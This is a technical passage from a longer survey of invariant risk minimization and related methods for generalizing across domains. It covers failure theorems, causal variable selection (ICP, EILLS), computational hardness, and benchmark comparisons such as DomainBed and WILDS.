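The left side is the strength of the reversed signal. The right side contains the strength of the stable features, the imbalance between the labels (as the log-odds $\beta_0$) and the spread of ERM's predicted log-odds. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how well ERM's weights on the unstable features suit each training domain. Under this condition, the predicted log-odds for examples with label $+1$ are Gaussian with a mean at least two standard deviations below zero, so ERM gets at least 97.7% of these examples wrong. The constructed predictor can differ from ERM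 on a share $q$ of examples, so the paper states the constructed predictor's error as above $0.975 - q$.

Rosenfeld and his co-authors argue that the condition is easy to meet in high dimensions. They roughly estimate the left side as $d_e$ and the bracket on the right as $d_c + \sqrt{d_c + d_e}$, where $d_c$ is the number of stable features. With 100 stable and 1,000 unstable features, the left side is about 1,000 and the bracket is about 133.

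However, the predictor would not fail in a domain that exactly reverses a training domain, such as $\mu' = -\mu_1$. A ball surrounds $-\mu_1$, so the predictor would ignore the unstable features there and match the ideal predictor. It fails only in domains that reverse the correlations and are also far from the exact reversal of every training domain.

### How much the theorem proves

The theorem shows that a bad encoder with a nearly perfect objective exists, but not that training would find it. A network would have to learn the edges of balls in a thousand dimensions and change its behaviour there, with no training examples to reward it for doing so. Rosenfeld and his co-authors trained only linear predictors, so their experiments offer no evidence that real networks do this. But no examples outside the balls reward invariant behaviour either, so what a network does there depends on its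 architecture and training algorithm, not on the penalty.

The argument also applies beyond IRM, to every method that evaluates predictors on training data alone. If two predictors differ only where there are no training data, and such a method accepts one because it does well in training, it will accept the other too.

Kamath and colleagues object that the example relies on domains that barely overlap, which lets the encoder memorise the training domains. The proof only requires the new domain to lie apart from the training domains, which may overlap with one another. The objection is still a good one, because two Gaussian clouds of unit variance whose centres are 32 apart share practically no examples. But in Colored MNIST, every combination of digit and colour occurs in every domain and only the frequencies differ, so an encoder has no unseen region in which to switch its behaviour.

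This also limits the paper's conclusion that IRM works only if the training domains roughly cover all possible domains, in which case ERM should do just as well. The training domains of Colored MNIST are far from covering its test domain, yet IRM scored about 50 points higher than ERM there. Training data that cover the possible inputs seem to be enough, which is a weaker requirement than covering the possible domains.

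### Families of domains in which invariance extends

Overlap alone does not guarantee that an invariance found in training holds in other domains. Kamath and colleagues ask what would guarantee this for families of domains that depend on a parameter $\theta$.

Continuity is too weak. Their counterexample uses the two-bit model, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ again the error rates of shape and colour:

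$$(\alpha, \beta) = \begin{cases} \big(0.1,\ 1.2\,\theta\big) & 0 < \theta \le \tfrac14, \\ \big((6\theta - 1)/5,\ 0.3\big) & \tfrac14 < \theta < 1. \end{cases}$$

Suppose training includes all of the infinitely many domains with $\theta$ below $1/4$. The shape is 90% reliable in each of them, so the predictor $0.8X_1$ is invariant. Beyond $1/4$, the colour's reliability stays constant while the shape's falls. At $\theta = 7/12$ the shape carries no information, and as $\theta$ approaches 1 it almost always indicates the wrong label.

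The path has a kink at $1/4$, so it is not analytic. A function is analytic if a power series describes it around every point, and an analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. Kamath and colleagues prove a result for the case where the inputs and labels take finitely many values and every probability is an analytic function of $\theta$ on a connected open set. For almost any two distinct domains, every encoder that is invariant in both is then invariant in the whole family.

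The proof treats an encoder as sorting inputs into groups. The mean label in a group is a ratio of two analytic functions of $\theta$. If this ratio varies with $\theta$, the set of pairs $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ at which it takes the same value has zero area. The two-bit model has 15 possible groups, and the union of these 15 sets also has zero area. So if a pair of domains is chosen at random, then with probability 1 every encoder that is not invariant has a group whose mean label differs between the two domains.

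The guarantee is less useful for images. It puts no lower bound on the exposed difference, and there are so many ways to group all possible images that some groups will have almost the same mean label in both domains. It also assumes the full IRM constraint. For the scalar condition behind IRMv1, the proof needs infinitely many training domains, because they must fill a region of the parameter space.

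When the inputs can take infinitely many values, Kamath and colleagues also need infinitely many domains for the full constraint, and they leave open whether a finite number could be enough. The Gaussian mixture shows that two domains are not enough in general. Its distributions vary analytically with the means of the unstable features, but a misleading encoder still satisfied the full constraint with $d_e$ or fewer domains.

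In *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023), Toyota and Fukumizu prove that a solution of the two-level problem has the lowest possible out-of-distribution risk, for both regression and classification, if four conditions hold and the model can represent every continuous function. They take their class of domains from earlier work by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, in which the target keeps the same distribution given certain features while the rest may vary. Their result is compatible with the theorem about the balls because that theorem concerns encoders that violate the constraint by an undetectably small amount. They list as open problems how practical optimisation methods behave and what happens when their conditions fail.

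### Recovering the hidden causes first

Another strategy is to assume more about the hidden variables, recover them, and only then look for the causes of the target. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, assume that hidden variables $X$ generate the observed input through the same function in every domain, plus noise, and that no unmodelled variable influences several of the others. They also assume that, given the target and the domain, the hidden variables have a density of the form

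$$p(X \mid Y, E) \propto Q(X)\, \exp\big[T(X) \cdot \lambda(Y, E)\big].$$

$T(X)$ is a list of $k$ summary statistics, at least two for each hidden variable, and $\lambda$ sets their weights for each combination of target value and domain. For a Gaussian variable, the statistics are $X$ and $X^2$. If the weights for $k+1$ combinations differ in $k$ independent ways, unlimited data determine the hidden variables up to their order and a simple transformation of each.

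Many domains are still needed if the label is yes or no. Ten hidden variables have at least 20 statistics and so require at least 21 combinations of label and domain, which means at least 11 domains. A target with many values can supply the combinations by itself. The condition also excludes the Gaussian mixture of Rosenfeld et al., because the variance of its stable features never changes and so the weight on the square of each one is constant.

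Once the variables are known, Lu and colleagues test them in pairs. Two causes of the same target become more dependent when the target is known. For example, if someone who never touched a toxin falls ill, that person is probably susceptible for some other reason. Finally, they train an ordinary predictor on the causes. In a new domain, they search for the hidden values that best reproduce each input.

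Lu and colleagues prove that the resulting predictor has the lowest possible out-of-distribution risk in the limit of infinite data. The result depends heavily on that limit. The assumed density is positive everywhere, so infinite data include examples from every region, however rare.

Their first experiment gives some idea of what happens with finite data. They took the three-variable regression, removed the target's own noise so that $Y = X_1$, and passed $X_1$ and $X_2$ through a random neural network with ten outputs. The noise in $X_2$ had a scale of 0.2 in one training domain, 2 in the other, and 100 in the test domain, with 1,000 samples per domain.

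| Method | Squared error in training | Squared error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.06 | 221 |
| IRM | 0.08 | 150 |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.29 | 28 |

The new method has by far the lowest test error of the three, but all three did much worse than always predicting zero, which would have an error of about 1 because the target has a variance of 1. Replacing the new method's model of the hidden variables with a standard autoencoder, which has no identification guarantee, raised the test error to 1,175. Recovering the right variables evidently matters, though the new method did not recover them nearly well enough in the distant domain.

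Norman and Meir (2026), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning*, use no labels. They assume that each input combines invariant features with domain-specific ones, and look for the model that best reconstructs the data under that constraint. For linear Gaussian data, they propose a method related to principal component analysis that removes domain-specific directions. For nonlinear data, they propose an autoencoder with separate invariant and domain-specific parts, which can also re-create an example from one domain as it might have looked in another. Without labels, invariance can only refer to the distribution of the features. In the two-towns example, a method of this kind would therefore tend to treat exposure, the cause of the illness, as specific to the town.

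### Learnability and the number of samples

Even when the domains determine the invariant features, finding them may take too much computation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* constructs two-domain problems where this happens. The label depends on a large set of features through one hidden combination of a few of them. Another feature is a noisy copy of the label whose strength differs between domains. An exhaustive search can find the hidden combination with a number of samples polynomial in the size of the problem, but it needs exponential time. Any polynomial-time algorithm that came close to the right combination would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that the paper assumes is hard.

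The result depends on that assumption. A well-known conjecture about finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network makes the assumption plausible, but the paper does not derive it from that conjecture. The difficulty also has little to do with unstable correlations, because the misleading feature is easy to spot and the hidden combination would be just as hard to find with only one domain and no misleading feature.

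The paper's statistical results concern linear Gaussian data. Suppose that the invariant features span $k$ of the $d$ input dimensions, and that there are $m$ domains with $n$ samples each. If the domains differ enough and some regularity conditions hold, the best achievable squared error in locating the invariant subspace is of order

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{n\,m}.$$

The numerator is the number of parameters needed to specify the subspace, and the denominator is the total sample size. The estimator that achieves this rate may be too slow to compute.

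How much the domains differ matters too. Let $\gamma$ be the largest shift between domains in the mean of any unstable feature, given the stable ones. When the domains differ only in how strongly the target influences the unstable features, there is a critical number of samples per domain,

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{m\,\gamma^2}.$$

With fewer than half that many samples, no method can bring the worst-case error below a fixed constant. With more than twice that many, the squared error falls as $k(d-k)/(n\,m\,\gamma^2)$. Halving the difference between domains therefore quadruples the data required.

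Both results assume that the invariance criterion worsens at a steady rate with distance from the correct subspace. The paper does not derive this assumption in general. The threshold also requires the domains to differ along every unstable direction, which takes at least $d-k+1$ domains, or 17 when $d = 20$ and $k = 4$. Once $m$ reaches this minimum, it cancels the factor $d-k$, and the number of samples needed per domain is at most of order $k/\gamma^2$.

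The paper's simulations used 20 features, four of them invariant, but only four domains, so they do not test this threshold directly, though the results are consistent with its general direction. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly selected features from 20%, the rate expected by chance, to 100%. Increasing the number of samples from 200 to 2,000 raised it from 70% to 100%. Exhaustive search matched the accuracy of the best fast method with up to 27 times fewer samples.

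A test on the paper's own version of Colored MNIST is harder to reconcile with the theory. When colour was equally reliable in all training domains, accuracy on the worst-served group was 61% with IRM and 54% with ERM. When the domains differed strongly, it was 84% with IRM and 76% with ERM. IRM's advantage was nearly as large without the differences between domains that it is meant to exploit, so most of it probably came from some other effect of the penalty on training.

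Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a simpler rule for ordinary training, in which the samples needed per domain fall in proportion to $1/m$ until they reach a fixed minimum. The proof does not support this rule, because it assumes that one classifier fitted to all the domains has an average training loss no higher than separate classifiers fitted to each. In fact, the separate classifiers never have the higher average loss. For example, if two domains have opposite labels, each has a perfect classifier of its own, but any shared classifier is wrong half the time on average, however many samples there are.

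When the candidates are measured variables instead of hidden ones, the number of candidates adds little to the data required. Patel proves a finite-sample guarantee for finding the smallest invariant set among $d$ variables, under a margin condition that separates it from competing sets. The data needed to screen the candidates grows only with $\log d$. Most of the sample is needed to estimate how the target's distribution depends on the variables in a set.

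## Choosing among measured variables: identifying causes and the cost of the search

In a table of measurements, each column is already a separate variable, so an encoder only has to select columns and does not have to separate mixed causes and effects. For squared loss and a linear decoder, the least-squares coefficients of the selected columns must be the same in every domain. Ordinary regression can check any one subset, but $d$ columns have $2^d$ subsets, or about a million for 20 columns. Most methods for this problem also assume that no hidden common cause affects both the target and the inputs.

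### Testing every subset

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed testing all the subsets. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), asks of each subset $S$ whether one linear model on those columns,

$$Y^e = \sum_{j \in S} \gamma_j X_j^e + \varepsilon^e,$$

fits every domain, with the same coefficients, the same noise distribution, and noise independent of the chosen columns. The method keeps the subsets that the data do not reject and returns the columns that all of them share.

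The set of direct causes meets this condition as long as no domain intervenes on the target. A test at the 5% level therefore accepts that set at least 95% of the time, and whenever it does, every variable in the intersection of the accepted sets is a direct cause. The test needs no correction for the number of subsets, because wrongly accepting another subset can only shrink the intersection. The user also does not need to know which variables the interventions affected.

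*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three candidate columns that shows how the intersection can be empty. The only cause of $Y$ is $X_1$, which has variance 1, and $Y = X_1 + N(0,1)$. The other two columns, $X_2$ and $X_3$, are each a multiple of $Y$ plus noise, with total variance 1. In the first domain the multiplier is $2/3$ for both. In the second it is $1/2$ for $X_2$ and $1/4$ for $X_3$. With unlimited data, the regressions are as follows:

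| Columns used | Coefficients, domain 1 | Coefficients, domain 2 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Yes |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| $X_2$ | 1.33 | 1 | No |
| $X_3$ | 1.33 | 0.5 | No |
| $X_1, X_2$ | 0.2, 1.2 | 0.67, 0.67 | No |
| $X_1, X_3$ | 0.2, 1.2 | 0.93, 0.27 | No |
| $X_2, X_3$ | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.93, 0.27 | No |
| All three | 0.11, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.64, 0.64, 0.18 | No |

The empty set passes because $X_1$ is unchanged between the two domains, so $Y$ has variance 2 in both. ICP accepts the empty set and $\{X_1\}$, and their intersection is empty. In a third domain where $X_1$ had variance 4, $Y$ would have variance 5. ICP would then reject the empty set and return $X_1$.

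Peters and colleagues apply the same logic to data from gene-knockout experiments in yeast. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more when researchers had knocked out other genes than when they had not, which rules out the empty set. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so YPL273W is a plausible cause.

The usual version of ICP can also miss a cause because it fits one regression to the pooled data and checks only whether the errors have the same mean and variance in every domain. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* gives an example where the regression coefficient changes between domains but this check doesn't detect it. Let $Y = X_1 + N(0,1)$ and $X_2 = X_1 + U$, where $X_1$ and $U$ have variances 1 and 4 in one domain and 4 and 1 in the other. The coefficient on $X_2$ alone is 0.2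 in the first domain and 0.8 in the second. The pooled coefficient is 0.5, and its errors have variance 2.25 in both. ICP therefore accepts $\{X_2\}$ as well as $\{X_1\}$ and again returns the empty set. The confidence guarantee still holds, since an empty set contains no false causes.

Even when ICP returns a non-empty set, that set may not give a usable model. Suppose that $X_1$ and $X_3$ cause $Y$, that $X_2$ causes $X_3$, and that no domain changes the link from $X_2$ to $X_3$. Then $X_2$ can replace $X_3$ as a predictor, so both $\{X_1, X_2\}$ and $\{X_1, X_3\}$ are invariant, and ICP can return at most $X_1$. If it returns $X_1$, it has correctly identified a cause, but the regression on $X_1$ alone is not invariant.

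### Estimating the full set

Environment-invariant least squares (EILLS), from Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, looks for the most predictive invariant subset instead of the intersection. It minimises

$$\sum_e R^e(\beta) + \gamma \sum_{j:\,\beta_j \neq 0}\, \sum_e \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e - \beta \cdot X^e)\,X_j^e\big]\Big)^2.$$

The penalty is zero when, in every domain, the prediction errors are uncorrelated with each column the predictor uses. This means the same $\beta$ has to be the least-squares solution on those columns in every domain. Columns with a coefficient of zero do not count, so a variable caused by the target adds nothing to the penalty once the predictor drops it.

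The EILLS condition is stricter than IRMv1, which for a linear predictor tests only the sum $\sum_j \beta_j\, \partial R^e/\partial \beta_j$, whose terms can cancel. In the earlier example, where the link from $Y$ to its effect was 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, the predictor $(-0.80,\ 0.06)$ satisfied the IRM constraint and tied with the causal one. EILLS rejects it because the least-squares coefficients on both columns differ between domains. They are $(0.010,\ 0.099)$ in one and $(0.002,\ 0.050)$ in the other, so two domains are enough in this example.

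A column is spurious if, averaged over the domains, it is correlated with the target's noise. Suppose every subset that contains a spurious column has least-squares coefficients that differ between at least two domains. If $\gamma$ is also large enough, the causal coefficients are the only minimiser, so the method identifies them. Fan and colleagues show that a method that uses only linear information cannot identify them under a weaker condition on the domains. They also prove that, with enough data, EILLS attains the best possible error rate for ordinary linear regression.

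In the three-column example, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are spurious, and all six subsets containing either of them have coefficients that change, so the condition holds. The empty set and $\{X_1\}$ both have zero penalty, but $\{X_1\}$ has the lower total risk (2 rather than 4). EILLS therefore returns $X_1$, whereas ICP selected no variables from the same two domains. However, EILLS gives no warning when its condition fails, while ICP's guarantee still holds in that case.

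EILLS can fail with only two variables. Let $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, where $X_1$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are independent and each have variance $1/2$, and let $X_2 = sY + N(0,1)$, with $s = 1/2$ in one domain and $s = 2$ in the other. Regressing $Y$ on $X_2$ alone gives the coefficient $s/(s^2+1)$, which is 0.4 in both domains. The risks of this predictor are 0.8 and 0.2, while the causal predictor has risk 0.5 in each domain. Both totals are 1, so EILLS cannot distinguish the cause from the effect.

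Recovering the causal coefficients also matters for prediction. Fan and colleagues study the worst-case risk over all distributions in which the mean of $Y$ given its causes is unchanged, and the variance of $Y$ given those causes and the mean square of each column are at most $\sigma^2$. They prove that the causal coefficients $\beta^*$ minimise this risk, and that the worst-case risk of any other $\beta$ is higher by at least $\sigma^2\|\beta - \beta^*\|^2$. But this class of distributions is very broad, and a user who expects milder changes may do better with a predictor that keeps some effects of $Y$.

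### An adversary in place of correlations

A linear penalty can miss a relationship that changes in a nonlinear way. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, replace the correlations with a second network for each domain. The predictor $g$ minimises, and the networks $f^e$ maximise,

$$\sum_e \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y^e, g(X^e))\big] + \gamma \sum_e \mathbb{E}\Big[(Y^e - g(X^e))\,f^e(X^e) - \tfrac12 f^e(X^e)^2\Big].$$

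Each $f^e$ may use only the columns that $g$ uses. If the mean of $Y$ exceeds the prediction by $\delta$ at some value of those columns, the adversary's term there is $\delta f - f^2/2$, which reaches its maximum of $\delta^2/2$ at $f = \delta$. The penalty is therefore half the average squared gap between the prediction and the true conditional mean in each domain. A flexible adversary would detect the false solutions of the two-bit model, whose errors cancel only in aggregate.

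The identification condition has the same form as in the linear case, with conditional means in place of coefficients. Given enough data, the estimator converges to the invariant function about as fast as a regression given the right columns in advance. This guarantee applies to the exact solution of the minimax problem. In practice, the method has to choose columns by a smooth random approximation and alternate gradient steps, with no guarantee of reaching that solution.

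### Which effects of the target stay in

When the domains do not satisfy the conditions for finding exactly the causes, the selected set can still have a clear meaning. Gu and colleagues worked it out for structural equation models with arbitrary interventions on the inputs, leaving aside coincidences such as two changes that happen to cancel. The largest invariant set consists of

- the direct causes of the target,
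- any direct effect of the target that escapes intervention, provided that no other direct effect upstream of it has been changed, and
- the other direct causes of those surviving effects.

Suppose we want to predict illness using data from several towns. Illness causes fever, illness and fever both lead to hospital visits, and a seasonal virus also causes fever. If the towns differ only in how easily people can reach a hospital, a predictor that remains valid across towns must exclude hospital visits but can use fever. It should also use the virus, because a fever is weaker evidence of the illness in someone who has the virus. If the towns instead differ in how illness produces fever, perhaps because people in one town take more painkillers, the predictor must exclude both fever and hospital visits. Hospital visits depend partly on fever, so conditioning on them would make the prediction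 depend on the altered link.

To recover only the direct causes, then, the domains need only change each direct effect that has no other direct effect upstream of it, which here means fever alone. Gu and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient and, apart from degenerate cases, necessary. They call the selected variables "pragmatic direct causes" because the data contain no evidence against them. If fever is selected, it gets this label even though it causes only the trip to the hospital in this example. Keeping it is still right for prediction, as long as new domains alter only the variables that the training domains altered.

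Columns unrelated to the target's noise, such as distance from the factory in the two-towns example, can also remain, though ordinary variable selection can remove them.

### Why no fast method works on every table

ICP and the exact version of EILLS both search through subsets of the columns. Gu and colleagues proved in 2025 that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty subset has the same non-zero least-squares coefficients in two domains. They assume unlimited data, so the input is each domain's covariance matrix of the columns and vector of covariances with the target. NP-hardness means that an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input would yield a similarly fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

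The proof translates a known hard problem, 3SAT, into a question about regressions. A 3SAT formula is a list of $k$ clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. Each clause fails for one of the eight settings of its three variables and holds for the other seven. For each clause, the translation creates one column per satisfying setting. It then adds one extra column, so $d = 7k+1$.

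In the first domain the columns are uncorrelated, with variance 1 and covariance 1 with the target. Every selected column then has coefficient 1, whatever the others are, so an invariant subset must have coefficients of 1 in the second domain as well. The covariances there turn the least-squares equations into counting rules. For each selected setting,

$$5d + (\text{selected settings that conflict with it}) + \tfrac12\,[\text{extra column selected}] = 5d + \tfrac12,$$

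and for the extra column,

$$5d + \tfrac12\,(\text{number of selected settings}) = 5d + \tfrac{k}{2}.$$

Two settings conflict if they belong to the same clause or give a shared variable opposite values. If the subset omits the extra column, the left side of the first equation is a whole number and the right side is not, so the subset must include that column. The first equation then holds only if no two chosen settings conflict, and the second only if there are exactly $k$ of them. The subset therefore contains one setting per clause, all compatible, and these settings give a solution of the formula. Conversely, every solution of the formula gives an invariant subset.

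The translation preserves the number of solutions, so a formula with a single solution produces a table with a single invariant subset, and such a table meets the identification condition. Deciding whether a formula has a solution remains hard even if it is guaranteed to have at most one. The proof uses randomness, so a fast algorithm for this case would give fast randomised algorithms for the other problems. The search is therefore hard even when there is at most one invariant subset to find.

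If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can answer the question for every table or guarantee a good approximation. Gu and colleagues show that, for any fixed $\epsilon > 0$, such an algorithm's relative prediction error must exceed $d^{-\epsilon}$ on some tables, even with more data. Prediction is easier in sparse regression, where fast methods such as the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, predict reasonably well even when they select the wrong columns. Researchers suspect that P ≠ NP, but nobody had proved it by early December 2026.

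This result concerns the worst case, and the proof uses tables built to be difficult. The problem stays hard even when one domain has uncorrelated columns, when each column is correlated with only a few others, and when every wrong subset gives clearly different predictions in the two domains. But a table with 15 columns has only 32,768 subsets of columns to check, and real tables may have structure that a method can exploit.

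### Moving between prediction and causes

One such structure is that small groups of columns are already invariant. Gu and colleagues use it in an estimator that replaces the all-or-nothing penalty with a weighted one:

$$\tfrac12\,(\text{average risk}) + \gamma \sum_j w_j\,|\beta_j|.$$

In the simplest version, $w_j$ measures how much the coefficient of a regression on column $j$ alone varies between domains. A cause that is uncorrelated with the other causes has weight zero, while an unstable effect has a positive weight. The problem is convex and easy to solve. If the causes are correlated, a cause's coefficient may also vary between domains when it is the only column in the regression, so the general version takes the smallest variation over all groups of up to $k$ columns that include $j$. This version recovers the causal coefficients if the identification condition holds and every cause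 belongs to some invariant group of that size. With a larger $k$, the method works on more tables but takes more computation, since the number of groups grows roughly as $d^k$.

In the three-column example, the weights are 0, $1/6$ and $5/12$. The paper prints $1/4$ for the last weight, but its formula gives $5/12$. The next table shows how the solution changes as $\gamma$ increases and the results of testing it in two new domains, in which both effects multiply $Y$ by the same number.

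| $\gamma$ | Coefficients on $X_1, X_2, X_3$ | Risk, effects at 0.3 | Risk, effects at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43, 0.75, 0.29 | 1.07 | 3.84 |
| 2 | 0.78, 0.38, 0 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| 3.5 or more | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

With $\gamma = 0$, the method is ordinary training on the pooled data, and when $\gamma \geq 3.5$ it returns the causal predictor. As $\gamma$ increases between these values, the method drops the less stable effect first. The intermediate solution is the best of the three when the effects weaken moderately, and the causal one is best when they reverse. For every $\gamma$, the solution is optimal against the set of changes that shift the covariance of column $j$ with the target by at most $\gamma w_j$.

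Gu and colleagues used the estimator to predict the daily returns of two real-estate stocks, using the returns of other large American stocks and the previous day's returns. They trained on two periods of 100 days, tuned on the next 200 days and tested on four later periods. In the worst test period, the method explained on average 13% of the variation in one stock and 5% in the other. For both stocks, three of the four rival methods did worse than always predicting zero, and the fourth did so for one. The method had modest success at stable prediction, but this test can't show whether it identified causes, because nobody knows the true causes of a stock's return.

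### Searching with a certificate

A solver can still find and certify the best subset in a particular table, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, October 2026) presents a method that does this. It uses a stricter definition of invariance, which requires both the least-squares coefficients and the risk to be the same in every domain. In the two-column example where EILLS failed, the risks of the effect are 0.8 and 0.2, so the stricter definition excludes it. In the paper's simulation of a similar case, with eight irrelevant columns and 500 samples per domain, EILLS frequently selected the effect.

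Like V-REx, this method requires equal risk across domains, which is safe only if the target's own noise never changes. It would reject the causal predictor in the three-variable regression that introduced IRM, as ICP does. If an analyst suspects that the target is noisier in some domains, a condition on the coefficients alone is a better choice.

The method gives each subset a score, the squared differences between domains in coefficients and in risk, and minimises the sum of the pooled risk, a multiple of the score and a charge for each column. A yes-or-no variable records whether each column is in. Two constraints link it to the regressions: a column that is out has coefficient zero, and a column that is in must be uncorrelated with the errors. At a least-squares solution the risk is

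$$\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \sum_j \beta_j\,\mathbb{E}[X_j Y],$$

which is linear in the coefficients, so the squared difference in risk is convex. If the yes-or-no variables may take any value between 0 and 1, the whole problem becomes convex and its solution gives a lower bound on the best possible score. A solver can discard whole families of subsets whose lower bound is worse than the best subset found so far. The distance between that subset and the overall lower bound is a certificate of how far from optimal the answer can be. Stopping early with a small gap adds at most a term proportional to the gap to the bound on the estimation error.

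A second procedure, like ICP, makes weaker claims. For each column, it finds the most invariant subset that leaves the column out. If even that subset is clearly not invariant, the column belongs to every invariant subset and must be a cause. This takes one search per column instead of one test per subset, and for large samples it keeps the chance of wrongly naming any column a cause below a chosen level. In simulations with ten columns, of which four or five were causes, it found more causes than ICP while staying within its error limit.

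The authors criticise IRM because it does not guarantee recovery of the causes, even in linear models, and because its usual implementation is a heuristic that is sensitive to tuning and initialisation. IRM also accepts more subsets than their definition does, because it does not require equal risks. These criticisms are fair for tabular data, but their own method would have nothing to select when every input is a mixture, as with pixels.

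In a simulation with ten domains and a growing number of columns, the new method recovered the causes much more accurately than IRM, ICP, EILLS and four other methods. It used a fast heuristic that adds or removes one column at a time, because the exact solver's running time rises steeply with the number of columns. The heuristic gives no certificate by itself, but in a separate comparison it was practically as accurate as the exact solver. To keep the exhaustive methods feasible, the table was first cut to 10 columns for ICP and 15 for EILLS. ICP therefore could not have found all the causes in tables of 30 or more columns, nor EILLS in tables of 40 or more, because there were more causes than columns left after the cut.

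The last test used a physical device with known causal relationships, a tunnel containing a controllable light source, two rotating polarisers and several sensors. The target was an infrared reading, and five of the 11 candidate variables were its true causes: the lamp's red, green and blue settings and the angles of the two polarisers. Each domain contained 1,000 measurements taken under a different manipulation. As the number of domains grew towards ten, the new method best balanced finding causes with avoiding false ones. EILLS nearly matched that balance but selected substantially more non-causes. The adversarial neural method found none of the causes, even after 10,000 training steps and more than 1,000 seconds, although the polarisers' nonlinear effect should have favoured it over linear regression.

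## Photographs: comparisons with ordinary training and the role of pretrained encoders

A network trained on photographs has to learn its features as well as the rule that combines them, because photographs, unlike tables, have no columns to choose from. IRM's best-known success on images was on Colored MNIST, where its inventors had added the misleading feature themselves. Two of those inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), then compared IRM with rival methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, mostly on ordinary photographs and drawings. They found that neither IRM nor any other method was clearly better than carefully implemented ERM.

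### DomainBed

Their testbed, DomainBed, contains seven datasets. Two are versions of MNIST, with coloured or rotated digits, and a third is the wildlife camera collection of Beery and colleagues. The other four are PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), VLCS (four collections of photographs), Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) and DomainNet (a much larger set in six styles). Each domain serves in turn as the unseen test domain, while the networks train on the rest.

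The nine algorithms were ERM, IRM, four methods that match feature distributions across domains, and three others. On every dataset except the two MNIST ones, they all fine-tuned the same network, ResNet-50, with the same random crops, flips and colour changes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 randomly drawn settings for each algorithm and test domain. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

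Someone then has to pick one of the 20 settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to do this, because any choice relies on an untestable assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains. They compared three rules:

1. Set aside a fifth of the images in each training domain and pick the setting with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
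2. Hold out one training domain at a time and pick the setting with the best average on the held-out domains. This assumes that all the domains come from one wider population.
3. Pick the setting with the highest accuracy on images from the test domain. Nobody can do this with a truly unseen domain, so they do not count it as a valid benchmark. They allowed each method only 20 looks at the test domain and no early stopping.

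| How the settings were chosen | ERM | IRM | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Held-out training domains | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. ERM also scored 0.8 to 2 points above the best published result on each of the four datasets compared. The paper attributes this to the larger network, the image changes and careful tuning. Many earlier methods had therefore looked good partly because they had been compared with a weak version of ERM.

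The gap between IRM and ERM varies widely across datasets. Under the first rule, about five sixths of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% and ERM 41.2%, while IRM was slightly ahead on VLCS and the wildlife images. Under the third rule, IRM leads only because of Colored MNIST, where it scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM was 1.8 points behind on average.

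### Later comparisons

DomainBed's tasks are somewhat artificial. The DomainBed paper acknowledges that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect some labelled cartoons. WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, instead uses shifts that occur in practice, such as those between tissue slides from different hospitals or satellite images from different regions. IRM was one of its original baselines and did not consistently improve on ERM. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) summarises WILDS as showing that a large gap remains on natural shifts, even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks.

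The ranking is much the same in newer results. In *A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues report results for ten methods on five image datasets, where ERM averages 71.8% and IRM 71.6%. On DomainNet the two are now almost level, at 47.4% and 47.3%, so problems with training or tuning probably caused IRM's large deficit there in 2020.

SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many points in training and imposes no invariance, was the best of the ten, at 73.8%. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that, across the wider literature, methods based on invariance have not consistently beaten ERM in fair comparisons, while methods that combine several networks have.

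### Whether these photographs can test the idea

A tie with ERM could mean that IRM fails on photographs, or that the photographs contain nothing for it to remove. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not which label an image should have. For example, a sketch of a dog and a photograph of a dog should both be labelled "dog". If so, the object's shape is fully informative in the sense of Ahuja and colleagues, the IRM constraint cannot exclude a redundant background feature, and the theory predicts a tie.

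Data augmentation narrows the gap further, because random colour shifts and occasional conversion to grey discourage a network from relying on colour, whichever objective it minimises.

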